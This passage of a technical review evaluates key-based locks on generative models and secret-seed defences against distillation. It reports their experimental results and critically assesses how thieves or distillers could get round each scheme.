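PSNR and SSIM are good measures here because the attacker wants one specific picture, not just an attractive one. On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, the typical error is about 14 with the correct key and about 130 with the wrong one. The correct key recovers a recognisable but inexact picture. The terms cancel exactly in the algebra, but computer arithmetic introduces rounding errors, and Stable Diffusion loses some detail whenever it compresses a picture into a latent. More steps or stronger keyed noise make the rounding errors worse.

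The same comparison includes Tanaka and Nakamura's mask, with the FID scores from their face experiment, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that their own scheme blocks unauthorised users more effectively. The tasks are too different to support that conclusion, since the mask was tested on generating new faces with a locked model and Zhang and colleagues' scheme on recovering given photographs with an open one. Zhang and colleagues' table also lists an FID of 423.6 for the mask without a key, a score that Tanaka and Nakamura said they could not compute.

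With variance 1, the keyed noise is about as strong as the network's own predictions, so a wrong key introduces a large error from the first step. That error alone may explain the ruined images. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute them to exponential amplification, in which each step enlarges the errors of earlier ones. However, their analysis places the exponential growth in the encryption direction, while O-BELM's decryption is stable, meaning that a disturbance can grow only up to a fixed multiple of its original size.

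Zhang and colleagues also give a security proof for an attacker who can have chosen pictures encrypted and then tries to tell which of two pictures a new latent encrypts. The proof assumes the exponential growth, which they checked with the network's contribution switched off. From the proof, they estimate that an attack at 20 steps would take about 3.7 million hours. That corresponds to some 14 billion encryptions, or roughly $2^{34}$, while cryptographers usually aim for something nearer $2^{128}$. The attacker's estimated advantage is about 18 times larger at 200 steps than at 10, although by their theorem it should shrink exponentially as steps are added, given a suitable noise schedule. The attacker needs the key holder's system to perform the encryptions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting requests and changing keys.

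The protection slows sampling moderately. A full cycle of 20 steps takes 1.85 seconds, compared with 1.21 seconds for the same sampler without a key. That is 53% longer, not the "less than 5%" stated in the paper's introduction. A method based on homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, took 32 seconds.

When the researchers added a small amount of noise to an encrypted latent and decrypted it with the same model, the picture was lost (6.4 decibels). Storing the latent with lossy compression would probably ruin the picture too. Decrypting with a different version of Stable Diffusion worked better the more closely the two versions were related.

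The intermediate latents produced during decryption also need protection. Someone who copies one from memory has a picture that the correct key has already partly denoised, and the few remaining steps may not be enough to keep the rest of it hidden. Zhang and colleagues advise running the entire decryption in a trusted environment, so their scheme still needs a private computer even though the model is public.

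## Can secret random seeds stop customers from copying a model?

A paying customer can collect enough good outputs to train a rival model, which is called distillation. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can also keep secret the random numbers it chooses for each answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose these numbers so that every account gets normal, full-quality answers, but answers pooled from many accounts are much less useful for training.

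They focus on pooled accounts because a single account that sends a huge number of requests in a short time is easy to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which an honest user could easily reach. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

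### The same seed for every account's t-th request

The method treats a generative model as a fixed function $x=G(q,\epsilon)$, in which the same prompt $q$ and the same noise $\epsilon$ always give the same output $x$. In a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler, $\epsilon$ is the initial noise. In a language model, the network gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, the sampler adds a random number $\epsilon_i$ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and the highest total wins:

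$$w=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+\epsilon_i)$$

This method selects each token with exactly the probability the network assigned to it, so it is ordinary sampling with all the randomness coming from one source.

The simplest version of the method is for a model without prompts, such as one that makes random faces:

1. The server keeps a counter for each account and adds one at every request, which gives the request number $t$.
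2. A secret function turns $t$ into a seed, and different values of $t$ always give different seeds.
3. A pseudorandom generator with a secret key turns the seed into noise with the usual distribution.
4. The unmodified model generates an output from that noise.

The seed does not depend on the account's identity, so all accounts get the same noise on their first request and share a new noise on their second. But a single account never gets the same seed twice. To anyone without the key, its outputs look like independent samples from the model's true distribution. Diao and colleagues call the method lossless because this holds for every account.

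Suppose a distiller has 10 accounts and makes 1,000 requests with each. Ordinary sampling would provide 10,000 independent pictures. With shared seeds, the distiller gets ten copies of the same 1,000 pictures. If $\ell(x)$ is the training loss of the distiller's model (the student) on picture $x$, and $x_{t,k}$ is the $t$-th picture from account $k$, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\ell(x_{t,k})=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\ell(x_{t,1})$$

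The other nine accounts add no distinct pictures. Sending unequal numbers of requests doesn't help, because the number of distinct pictures equals the number of requests from the busiest account. To get 10,000 distinct pictures, one account would have to make all 10,000 requests.

The theory concerns the gap between the student's average loss on the collected samples and its expected loss on new ones. For $n$ independent samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

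$$2\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how easily the student could fit random patterns in $n$ samples. Both terms typically shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. With $K$ accounts of $T$ requests each, shared seeds reduce $n$ from $KT$ to $T$. In the example, the limit on the gap grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. A looser upper limit does not prove that the student gets worse. However, Diao and colleagues cite classical results that limits of this kind are tight up to a constant factor.

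### Sorting prompts by meaning

Sharing seeds across accounts by request number fails when customers write their own prompts. If one account's fifth request is for a lighthouse and another's is for a bowl of soup, the same noise produces two very different pictures, and a student model can learn from both. A distiller could defeat this simple scheme by sending the same prompts from each account in a different order.

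The full method therefore sorts prompts into secret groups by meaning. The server converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then assigns it to the group with the nearest of many stored centres. Each account has a separate counter for every group, and the seed depends on the group and the count within it. Two accounts' third requests about lighthouses therefore get the same noise, even if one comes much later.

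How much this hurts a distiller depends on how they split prompts among accounts. Suppose the 10 accounts' prompts fall into 50 groups. If every account sends 20 prompts from each group, the 10,000 requests use only 50 × 20 = 1,000 noise patterns. But if each account sends 200 prompts from each of five groups that no other account uses, no two requests share noise, and the distiller gets 10,000 independent samples.

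For $N$ groups, the theorem of Diao and colleagues limits the gap to

$$2\mathfrak{R}_{NT}+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2NT}}+2L_\ell(1+L_G)R+\Delta$$

$R$ is the largest distance between a prompt and its group's centre, $L_G$ and $L_\ell$ limit how quickly the output and the loss can change, and $\Delta$ allows for chance variation in how often each group appears. The theorem assumes that every prompt is assigned to the right group and that requests are spread evenly over all $NT$ combinations of group and count. It also assumes that, with the same noise, a small change in the prompt makes only a small change in the output. This last assumption is doubtful for language models, where one different word early in an answer can change everything after it.

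The theorem predicts a substantial loss for the distiller only when there are far fewer groups than accounts. The paper's experiments don't meet that condition. The image test has 50 accounts and groups of four ImageNet classes, which makes 250 groups if it uses all 1,000 classes. The language tests have 7,500 or 20,000 groups and only ten versions of each prompt. The measured losses probably come from spreading similar requests across accounts, which a distiller can avoid.

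### What the experiments measured

In the image test, Diao and colleagues trained a small diffusion model (31 million parameters) on a million images from a larger one, the teacher. They used two teachers, with 777 million and 125 million parameters. They also tried mixing shared and fresh noise:

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{shared}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon_{\text{fresh}}$$

The mixture has the same distribution as ordinary noise for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A second setting, $\beta$, is the probability that the server puts a request in its proper group rather than a random one. The student's FID against real images was:

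| $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 21.1 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 29.8 | 25.9 |

Full sharing seriously harmed the student. With the larger teacher, the student's loss fell from 0.301 to 0.130 on its training images but rose from 0.340 to 0.848 on new ones, which suggests it had memorised its small set of distinct examples. The teachers' images for a single honest account scored 2.1 and 3.5. But at 0.7, the student was almost as good as with ordinary sampling. Diao and colleagues always changed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together, so the results don't show whether the fresh noise or the sorting errors weakened the defence more.

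For language, the teacher was Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. It answered ten versions of each maths or programming problem, the original and nine rewordings. Prompts in the same group shared a seed with probability 0.7. The students' accuracy was:

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
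| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence reduced the benefit of copying, but the students still kept between 56% and 81% of their gains. The paper's text reports larger reductions on GSM8K, but these don't match the accuracies in its table. Diao and colleagues did not compare their method with any other defence. They also did not train a student on one answer per problem, which would have shown whether the other nine versions were worthless to the distiller.

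### How a distiller could get round it

A distiller with one large account gets independent, full-quality samples, so the method works only if the provider limits how much each account can request. Diao and colleagues also concede that the method is weaker against someone copying a model's general abilities, because the requests then fall into many groups and share less noise.

The paper acknowledges that a distiller might work out the secret groups, then keep similar prompts in one account or reword them so that they land in different groups. It describes this as very difficult, but not formally guaranteed to be so. The language test suggests an easier attack. A distiller with 7,500 problems, ten versions of each and ten accounts could give each account 750 problems in all ten versions, instead of one version of all 7,500. Each account would still make 7,500 requests, but all ten versions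 of a problem would get different seeds. The distiller would only need to know which prompts are rewordings of each other, not which groups they belong to. The provider could look for accounts that keep asking the same question, but the paper tests neither the attack nor this defense.

Shared noise may also be easy to notice, because with full sharing, two new accounts that send the same first prompt get the same output. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies that distillers already check output quality to detect countermeasures. Honest customers might notice too, since two businesses that use the same words to ask for a logo could receive the same one. Mixing in fresh noise would avoid exact copies, but in the image test, the setting with 30% fresh noise barely affected the student.

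With shared seeds, researchers who use several accounts to evaluate a model would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest giving them separate access without shared seeds. That access would need careful checks, because Anthropic says distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its routes for education, security research and startups.

The method also requires a closed service in which the provider draws the noise, so a hosted service that lets customers choose their own seeds would have to remove that option. Unlike a key that changes the noise distribution, the method does not protect stolen weights, because the thief can use fresh random numbers. Learning the generator's key would not help a distiller much, since the server would still give every account the same noise. Learning how prompts are assigned to groups would help more.

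### Defences that alter the answers

Many other defences make the answers themselves worse for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a model trained on it. It then adds that estimate, $\Delta_i$, to the token's score:

$$w=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+\lambda\Delta_i+\epsilon_i)$$

A larger $\lambda$ harms the student more. Antidistillation sampling changes the scores $z_i$, so honest customers also get worse answers, whereas Diao and colleagues control only which accounts share $\epsilon_i$.

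*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that on GSM8K, this method can cut the student's accuracy by about 40% if the provider accepts a 20% drop in the teacher's. Honest users then have to ask again when an answer is wrong. A distiller can do the same and also delete the repetitive passages that the method tends to produce. With those deletions and an average of two requests per prompt, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest settings. At stronger settings, it came close to full recovery when the distiller retried only about as often as an honest user would need to. Extra accounts make such retries easier.

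The damage to the student may also be temporary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained students further by rewarding them for correct answers. This extra training almost eliminated the student's disadvantage when antidistillation sampling had reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%. The disadvantage lasted only when the teacher had lost 86% of its accuracy, which would make the teacher useless to customers. Nobody has reported a similar test of shared seeds.

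Other methods try to limit the harm to customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the teacher's written reasoning, so that the rest stays coherent. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the reasoning, and reduced a student's score on a general-knowledge test to about 10%, close to random guessing. But *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) points out that honest users need readable reasoning as well as a correct final answer. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations of output-level defences and found that most gave limited protection against even the simplest attacker.

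AI companies also replace their models' full reasoning with summaries, which deprives honest users of detail. Javaheri and colleagues used a weak model to expand such summaries into plausible reasoning. After further training, student models taught with the expanded versions did about as well as those taught with the original reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. That figure doesn't measure how good the distillers' models become.

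Shared seeds might strengthen a defence that alters the answers. Customers can get around such a defence by retrying, because each attempt is an independent draw. With full sharing, a second account asking the same question at the same count would get the same bad answer, but retries from the first account would still work. Nobody has reported testing shared seeds with this kind of defence.

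## How can the network itself be trained to require a key?

A network can be trained to take a key as an extra input and work well only when the key is correct. This approach is more general than shared seeds, which don't protect stolen weights, or a secret noise mask, which suits only models that start from noise. Most schemes of this kind use a static key, which works on every input. An attacker who has the weights can search them for that key, so the newest scheme computes a separate signature for each input.

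### Audio decoders with personal keys

Singh and colleagues at Sony AI locked two networks of the kind used as the last stage of an audio generator. HiFi-GAN turns a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is over time, into speech. Encodec's decoder turns compressed codes into music. Many generators work on compressed audio and need such a decoder to produce sound, although neither network composes anything itself.

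Each bit of a user's 16-bit key selects a learned list of numbers. A small network, the key encoder, processes these lists, and the decoder adds the result to the output of its second layer. In training, half the keys come from the valid set and half from outside it. With a valid key, the decoder learns to match the original decoder's audio, and also to hide the key in the sound so that a separate, frozen watermark reader can recover it. With an invalid key, the loss is

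$$\max\left(0,\;B-\|W_{\text{ref}}-W'\|\right)$$

where $W'$ is the new output and $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the original decoder's watermarked audio. This pushes the output away from the good version until the distance reaches $B$. The researchers start $B$ at 0.005 and double it every 5,000 training steps, so the task gets harder gradually. Another term trains a small classifier to tell valid from invalid keys by looking at the key encoder's output.

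Sixteen audio engineers rated the results from 1 (completely unnatural) to 5 (completely natural):

| Audio | Speech | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Recording with an ordinary watermark | 4.35 | 3.92 |
| Locked decoder, valid key | 3.17 | 3.76 |
| Locked decoder, invalid key | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Invalid keys clearly ruined the sound, but speech made with a valid key scored more than a point below the recordings. The listening test did not include the unlocked HiFi-GAN, so it can't show how much of that loss comes from the lock. Singh and colleagues say the audible distortion still needs to be fixed.

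The watermark in the speech survived compression, resampling and added noise with at least 99% accuracy. In the music, accuracy was 97% without distortion and 88% after resampling. If those figures count individual bits and the errors are independent, 97% accuracy recovers a complete 16-bit key only about 61% of the time. An owner could combine readings from several clips or look for the closest valid key. Singh and colleagues also tried to destroy the watermark by adding random noise to the output of every layer of the speech model. Noise strong enough to erase the key also badly damaged the audio.

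The short key is a more serious weakness. Singh and colleagues ran the speech model with all 65,536 keys on 200 clips, so an attacker with the weights can presumably do the same. They also found that a key's quality varies little from clip to clip, so a few clips are enough to recognise a working key.

A longer key would stop this search. In a test with more possible keys and the same 655 valid ones, good and bad keys still gave clearly different results. But the attacker could skip the key and search for the numbers that the key encoder adds to the decoder. Those numbers depend only on the key, so one good set would work for every clip. Singh and colleagues don't report trying this search or fine-tuning the model to remove the lock.

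### What happens if training omits wrong keys

*PCDiff*, by Gai and colleagues, locks the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a 128-bit key. An embedding turns the key $K$ into a list of numbers $V$. A dynamic convolution, an image filter whose weights depend on $V$, processes the decoder's features $F$, and the layer adds the result to what it received:

$$F'=F+\text{DynamicConv}(F,V),\qquad V=\text{Embedding}(K)$$

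Gai and colleagues insert these key layers together with other new layers that have the same structure as the decoder's own. They freeze the original layers, so that existing watermarks keep working, and train only the new ones. If $I$ is the original model's picture and $I'$ is the locked model's picture with the correct key, the loss is

$$L=\text{MAE}(I',I)+\text{LPIPS}(I',I)$$

where MAE is the mean absolute pixel error. This loss has no term for wrong keys. It rewards good pictures with the correct key, but nothing in it rewards bad pictures without it.

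Yan studied this problem in classifiers and calls it key absorption. When training uses only correct keys, the later layers can learn to cancel the key's effect, so a wrong key reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier that multiplied its features by the key signal scored 90.4% with correct keys, 90.1% with wrong keys and 81.8% with none. When Yan added the signal instead of multiplying by it, wrong-key accuracy fell to 31.7%, so absorption depends on the design as well as the training loss. Yan's remedy is to train on wrong keys too. The best version adds a "reject" class and trains the classifier to choose it whenever the key is wrong.

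The results of Gai and colleagues look like a partial case of absorption. They tested three layouts on 500 images each, with the unlocked model's pictures as the reference. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then FID:

| New middle blocks / upsampling layers | Correct key | Wrong key | Key layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 5 | 28.0 / 8.5 | 24.6 / 36.3 | 22.2 / 36.7 |
| 18 / 3 | 30.1 / 8.5 | 25.3 / 34.8 | 21.5 / 39.4 |
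| 18 / 7 | 28.4 / 11.3 | 22.3 / 44.3 | 17.3 / 63.8 |

In the first layout, the typical pixel error is about 10 out of 255 with the correct key and 15 with a wrong one. Gai and colleagues say that wrong-key pictures still resemble the normal ones but have visible artefacts and colour distortions. Qin and colleagues object that a thief can still get usable images this way, and these numbers support their objection.

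Gai and colleagues then tried to repair the damaged pictures. Real-ESRGAN, a program that sharpens and enlarges images, barely changed them. In the first layout, wrong-key pictures went from 24.6 to 24.4 decibels, and their FID improved slightly, from 36.3 to 34.2. Repainting them with a Stable Diffusion inpainting model made them worse (19.6 decibels and an FID of 75.4). So the damage is hard to undo automatically, but a thief would not need to undo it if the pictures were already good enough to use.

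The lock also has drawbacks for authorised users. It adds 18% to the number of parameters and increases average generation time by 10% in the first layout and 59% in the other two. Freezing the original layers did not fully protect one existing watermark, Stable Signature, whose bit accuracy fell from 98% to 90% on undistorted images.

### Finding the added layers

An attacker might remove the new layers and keep the original ones. Gai and colleagues tested this by deleting layers at random from the first layout, which badly degraded the pictures. In one test, however, they kept two of the eight middle blocks at random. The chance that both were original is 1 in 28, so that test mostly shows what happens when an attacker guesses wrong.

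For an attacker who tries every possibility, they count

$$\binom{m+2}{2}+(n+1)^3$$

combinations, where $m$ is the number of new middle blocks and $n$ the number of new upsampling layers. The first term counts the ways to pick the two original middle blocks out of $m+2$. The second covers the three upsampling stages, with $n+1$ options at each. Despite the claim of exponential growth, doubling $m$ multiplies the first term by only about four for large numbers of layers, and doubling $n$ multiplies the second by about eight.

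With $m=4$ and $n=1$, a layout from the watermark tests, the formula gives 15 + 8 = 23 combinations. The largest layout has 702, which would take about two hours to test. The formula may undercount, because the two terms should be multiplied, not added, if someone has to get both choices right at once. Multiplying gives 97,280 combinations for the largest layout, which would take about 12 days to test on one graphics card, though the search is still not exponential.

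An attacker probably doesn't need the search, because they could put the public decoder back. Training didn't change the denoiser, so its latents would still work with that decoder. Comparing the public file with the locked one should also show which layers are new. Zhang and colleagues object more generally that a decoder fine-tuned to need a key protects images only while the model stays inaccessible. If the owner's decoder had never been public, a thief would have to train a replacement, which would make the lock stronger.

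### Hiding one concept

A key can also unlock part of a model. In *Hiding and Recovering Knowledge in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Learnable Prompts*, Bui, Doan and colleagues (2024) hide chosen concepts, such as an object or an artist's style, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They note that users can bypass the model's separate safety filter by editing the open-source code, so they change the model's weights instead.

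Their key is a learned list of numbers, which the model combines with the text wherever the text guides the image. Let $\epsilon_\theta$ be the original model's noise prediction and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ the changed model's. For a hidden concept $c$, a neutral phrase $c_0$ such as "a photo" and a secret prompt $p$, training minimises

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c_0)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c,p)-\epsilon_\theta(c)\|^2$$

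The first term makes a request for the hidden concept behave like a request for "a photo". The second restores the concept when the secret prompt is present. Training alternates between changing the weights and improving $p$, which must stay close to the concept's ordinary representation.

In the main test, Bui and colleagues hid five of ten object classes, such as "church" and "golf ball", and repeated this for four different sets of five. An image classifier's first guess was the requested object in 78.0% of the original model's pictures. For hidden classes, this fell to 0.8% without the key and rose to 71.5% with it. Hiding some classes can also damage the others, which stayed at 75.3% when training named the concepts to preserve but fell to 26.6% when it didn't.

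Bui and colleagues describe their key as a deliberate backdoor trigger, but they don't test whether an outsider could find it. They learn $p$ by gradient descent, using a method adapted from one that learns new prompts from a few example pictures. Someone with the weights and some pictures of the hidden concept could try to find the key the same way. In this experiment they wouldn't need to, because the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public.

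### Locks that use a generator without locking one

Shi and colleagues' survey lists *PCDiff*, *ModelLock* and *FMLock* as examples of model locking. *ModelLock* uses a diffusion model, but it locks image classifiers, object detectors and models that outline objects.

*ModelLock* locks a classifier by editing 95% of its training pictures with a secret instruction, such as "with oil pastel", and keeping their correct labels. The other 5% stay unedited but get wrong labels. The trained model then works only on pictures that the user has edited in the same way. Averaged over several classifiers, accuracy was 5.7% on ordinary pictures and 92.3% on edited ones, compared with 93.9% for unlocked models.

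In a test with photographs of pets, the secret phrase alone gave limited protection, and most of the security came from keeping the editing model hidden. Attackers who knew the editing model but guessed the phrase reached an average of 62.8%. They reached only 6.5% when the owner also customised the editing model in a way they didn't know.

According to *ModelLock*, *FMLock* is an anonymous 2023 proposal for locking foundation models (large pre-trained models that people adapt to many tasks). Its key is a fixed pattern of Gaussian noise that the owner adds to the training samples. *ModelLock* argues that its own edits are harder to attack because they change with each picture. But *ModelLock*'s secret is also static, since the same phrase and editing model unlock every picture.

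### Two paths in one network

In *GoodDiffusion*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Qin and colleagues lock diffusion bridge models. These start from a degraded picture instead of pure noise and turn it into a clean one. If $y$ is the degraded picture and $x$ the clean one, the stages in between are

$$x_t=a_t\,y+b_t\,x+c_t\,\epsilon$$

As generation proceeds, $a_t$ falls from one to zero and $b_t$ rises from zero to one. The random part, $c_t\epsilon$, is zero at the start and end. The network learns to move the picture along this path.

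Qin and colleagues train one network on two kinds of path. In half of the training examples, the input carries a signature and the target is the clean picture. In the other half, the input has no signature and the target is a fixed warning image:

$$L=\tfrac12\,L(\text{signed}\to\text{clean})+\tfrac12\,L(\text{unsigned}\to\text{warning})$$

This is the reverse of an ordinary backdoor, in which a hidden pattern triggers the wrong output. It also avoids the gap in Gai and colleagues' loss function, because the network has a definite target for unauthorised inputs, much like Yan's reject class.

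They tested four bridge models on enlarging pictures, deblurring them and filling in missing parts. They measured protection by an abuse rate, the share of unauthorised outputs whose mean squared error from the correct picture is below a threshold. The rate never exceeded 0.06% for unsigned inputs.

### Recovering a static signature

The first version of *GoodDiffusion* has a static signature $k$, a small patch of faint noise that the owner adds to the same corner of every input. A thief who has the weights and some pairs of degraded and clean pictures can look for a substitute pattern $N$ by solving

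$$N^*=\arg\min_N\; L(y+N\to x)$$

The thief keeps the weights fixed. At each step, they calculate how a small change to each pixel of $N$ would affect the loss, then adjust all the pixels at once. This is the same loss used to train the network to accept the real signature, so the thief can use it to measure whether $N$ is improving. This method is much more efficient than guessing, and a longer key would not prevent it.

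Qin and colleagues prove that the best $N$ is exactly $k$ if the pictures follow a multidimensional bell curve, the network has learned its task perfectly, and the degradation loses no information. Under the first two assumptions, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Replacing $k$ with $N$ produces a mismatch proportional to $A(N-k)$, where $A$ is a matrix that describes the degradation. This mismatch must be zero at the optimum. Because the degradation loses no information, $A$ is invertible, so $N=k$.

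Real photographs don't follow a bell curve, and two of the three tasks clearly break the last assumption. The enlarging task, for example, starts from 64-by-64 pictures made by shrinking 256-by-256 ones, which discards most of the detail. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best $N$. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof. In it, the recovered pattern closely resembled the real patch and worked on most pictures. (The ICML abstract says the weakness is shown "empirically", while the full paper says "theoretically".)

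### A signature for each input

The final version replaces the patch with a second network, $g$, which computes a signature from the picture itself. The signed input is

$$\tilde y=0.9\,y+0.1\,g(y)$$

Qin and colleagues train $g$ together with the bridge model, and the owner keeps $g$ private. The signatures $g$ produces resemble their pictures in structure and texture. A thief who looks for one pattern that works on every picture can now find only a compromise between the signatures of different pictures.

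They ran the same attack on both versions, using one bridge model and photographs of celebrities. The PSNR and FID columns describe the pictures that the thief gets with the substitute pattern:

| Task | Static: abuse rate | Static: PSNR / FID | Per-input: abuse rate | Per-input: PSNR / FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 98.5% | 29.7 / 57 | 0% | 18.3 / 262 |
| Filling in gaps | 69.2% | 19.5 / 86 | 0% | 14.8 / 240 |
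| Deblurring | 100.0% | 25.5 / 66 | 0.04% | 20.5 / 125 |

Per-input signatures clearly defeat the attack that breaks static ones, but the near-zero abuse rates overstate the protection. Before the attack, unsigned inputs to the per-input model gave warning images at about 5.9 decibels. After it, deblurring reached 20.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 24 out of 255, down from about 130. The thief now gets a damaged picture instead of a warning image, which is the weakness that Qin and colleagues criticise in *PCDiff*.

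Qin and colleagues don't state the threshold. If it was the same for every task, it was probably above 20.5 decibels, because the deblurred pictures averaged 20.5 and almost none passed. Many of them could have missed it by a small margin. But if the blurred photograph the thief already has scores above 20.5 decibels against the clean one, the stolen model is making the picture worse, and Qin and colleagues don't report that score. To tell whether the output is worth stealing, one would need the threshold, the spread of scores and the score of the blurred input.

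### Other attacks on per-input signatures

In their appendices, Qin and colleagues test two stronger attacks. One is the failed attempt to train a substitute signature network for the unchanged bridge model. After 200 rounds, the substitute still produced only warning images, at 6.0 decibels. They suggest that the model has a sharp threshold and returns the warning image unless an input is very close to a properly signed one, which would give the thief little useful feedback for training the substitute.

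That explanation doesn't fit the result of the simpler attack very well. On the same task, adding a single pattern to every picture reached 18.3 decibels, well away from the warning image. A substitute network could in principle learn to add that same pattern, so it should be able to do at least as well. Its failure probably means that the training went badly, and is only weak evidence that no substitute exists.

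A thief could also search for a new signature for each picture. The attack on the static signature requires the clean picture, which the thief doesn't have for a new input. But in the enlarging task, the thief could shrink the model's output and check whether it matches the small original. Searching for a signature that passes this check would be slow, but the thief wouldn't need a single pattern that works for every picture. Qin and colleagues don't report trying this attack.

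Fine-tuning works much better than any of the searches. They retrained the locked enlarging model on ordinary unsigned pairs and compared it with a new model trained from scratch on the same schedule. Each cell gives PSNR, then FID:

| Training rounds | Stolen model, fine-tuned | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.3 / 75.2 | 31.3 / 22.4 |
| 100 | 30.3 / 45.2 | 31.9 / 24.6 |
| 200 | 31.7 / 22.5 | 32.2 / 25.2 |

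An authorised user of the locked model gets 30.7 decibels and an FID of 28.3. After 200 rounds, the thief's pictures are better than the authorised user's by both measures. The thief could also get the data easily, since anyone can make training pairs by shrinking photographs.

After 200 rounds, the fine-tuned copy had a better FID than the new model, contrary to the reply that it is no better. More importantly, the new model beat the authorised user's results after only 50 rounds, so this task is too easy to test whether the lock protects a valuable model. A large model that cost millions to train would be much harder to replace. This experiment can't show whether a thief could unlock such a model with a little fine-tuning, which is the question that matters commercially.

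The appendices also extend *GoodDiffusion* to text-to-image models, but the signature there is a special text prompt, which is again a static key. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the authorised pictures were about as good as the originals, while 3.3% and 4.5% of unauthorised requests still gave good pictures. Qin and colleagues call these results preliminary and don't report any attempt to recover the prompt from the weights. Their own argument against static signatures is a reason to expect that someone could recover it.

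### The cost to authorised users

Signing changes the input, and the network has to learn a second task, so some loss of quality is likely. Its size depends heavily on the bridge model and the task. These are some of the results on the celebrity photographs, again as PSNR and FID:

| Bridge model and task | Unlocked | Locked, signed input |
|---|---|---|
| DDBM-VP, enlarging | 32.4 / 12.7 | 32.1 / 16.2 |
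| DDBM-VE, enlarging | 32.0 / 13.4 | 28.0 / 28.6 |
| I2SB, deblurring | 32.1 / 28.8 | 28.9 / 29.9 |
| DBIM, deblurring | 45.4 / 0.9 | 38.5 / 6.3 |

Qin and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair for the first row but not for the second, where the FID more than doubles. In the last row, the typical pixel error rises from about 1.4 to 3.0, which few people would notice in a photograph but which might matter in scientific or medical work. The model also rejects some properly signed inputs, at most 0.31% of them in these tests.

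A stronger signature helps the model tell signed pictures from unsigned ones but lowers quality. When the signature made up only 1% of the input, the model let 15.9% of unsigned inputs through and refused 8.4% of signed ones. At 50%, it made no such mistakes, but quality fell to 25.7 decibels because the signature had replaced so much of the picture. Qin and colleagues settled on 10%.

### Running the signature service

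Because the signature network has to stay secret, the owner must run a signature service as long as anyone uses the model, and customers need a connection to it for every new picture. If the service fails or the owner closes it, customers' copies of the model produce only warning images.

On a single graphics card, signing a batch of 16 pictures takes about 0.2 seconds, while the bridge models need about one second for each of their many steps. The customer therefore does nearly all the computation, and the owner mostly has to keep the signing service secure and available. Qin and colleagues compare this service to commercial key-management services, which also keep keys separate from the systems that use them.

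Their signatures are not cryptographic digital signatures, and the only evidence that they are hard to forge is that the attacks in the paper failed. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a classifier that does use cryptographic signatures. The user signs one of the inputs with a secret key, and a verifier built into the model checks the signature. If it is valid, the model returns its normal answer, and otherwise it returns garbage. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. But the model computes its normal answer separately from the check, so a thief who can edit the model might remove the verifier. In *GoodDiffusion*, the same weights perform the check and generate the image, so there is no separate verifier to remove, although fine-tuning still removes the protection.

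## Do keys work for language models?

A key can make a language model useless to someone who runs it unmodified and without the key. Its ability to stop someone who retrains or rearranges the model depends on where the key is placed, and most designs have had little testing.

A language model has no initial noise that its owner could keep secret. It uses random numbers only to choose among tokens it has already scored, so any random numbers will work. A user can also avoid them by always taking the highest-scoring token. Researchers have therefore put the key in the prompt, in the hidden states (the lists of numbers passed from one layer of the network to the next) or in the arrangement of the weights.

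### Passwords in the prompt

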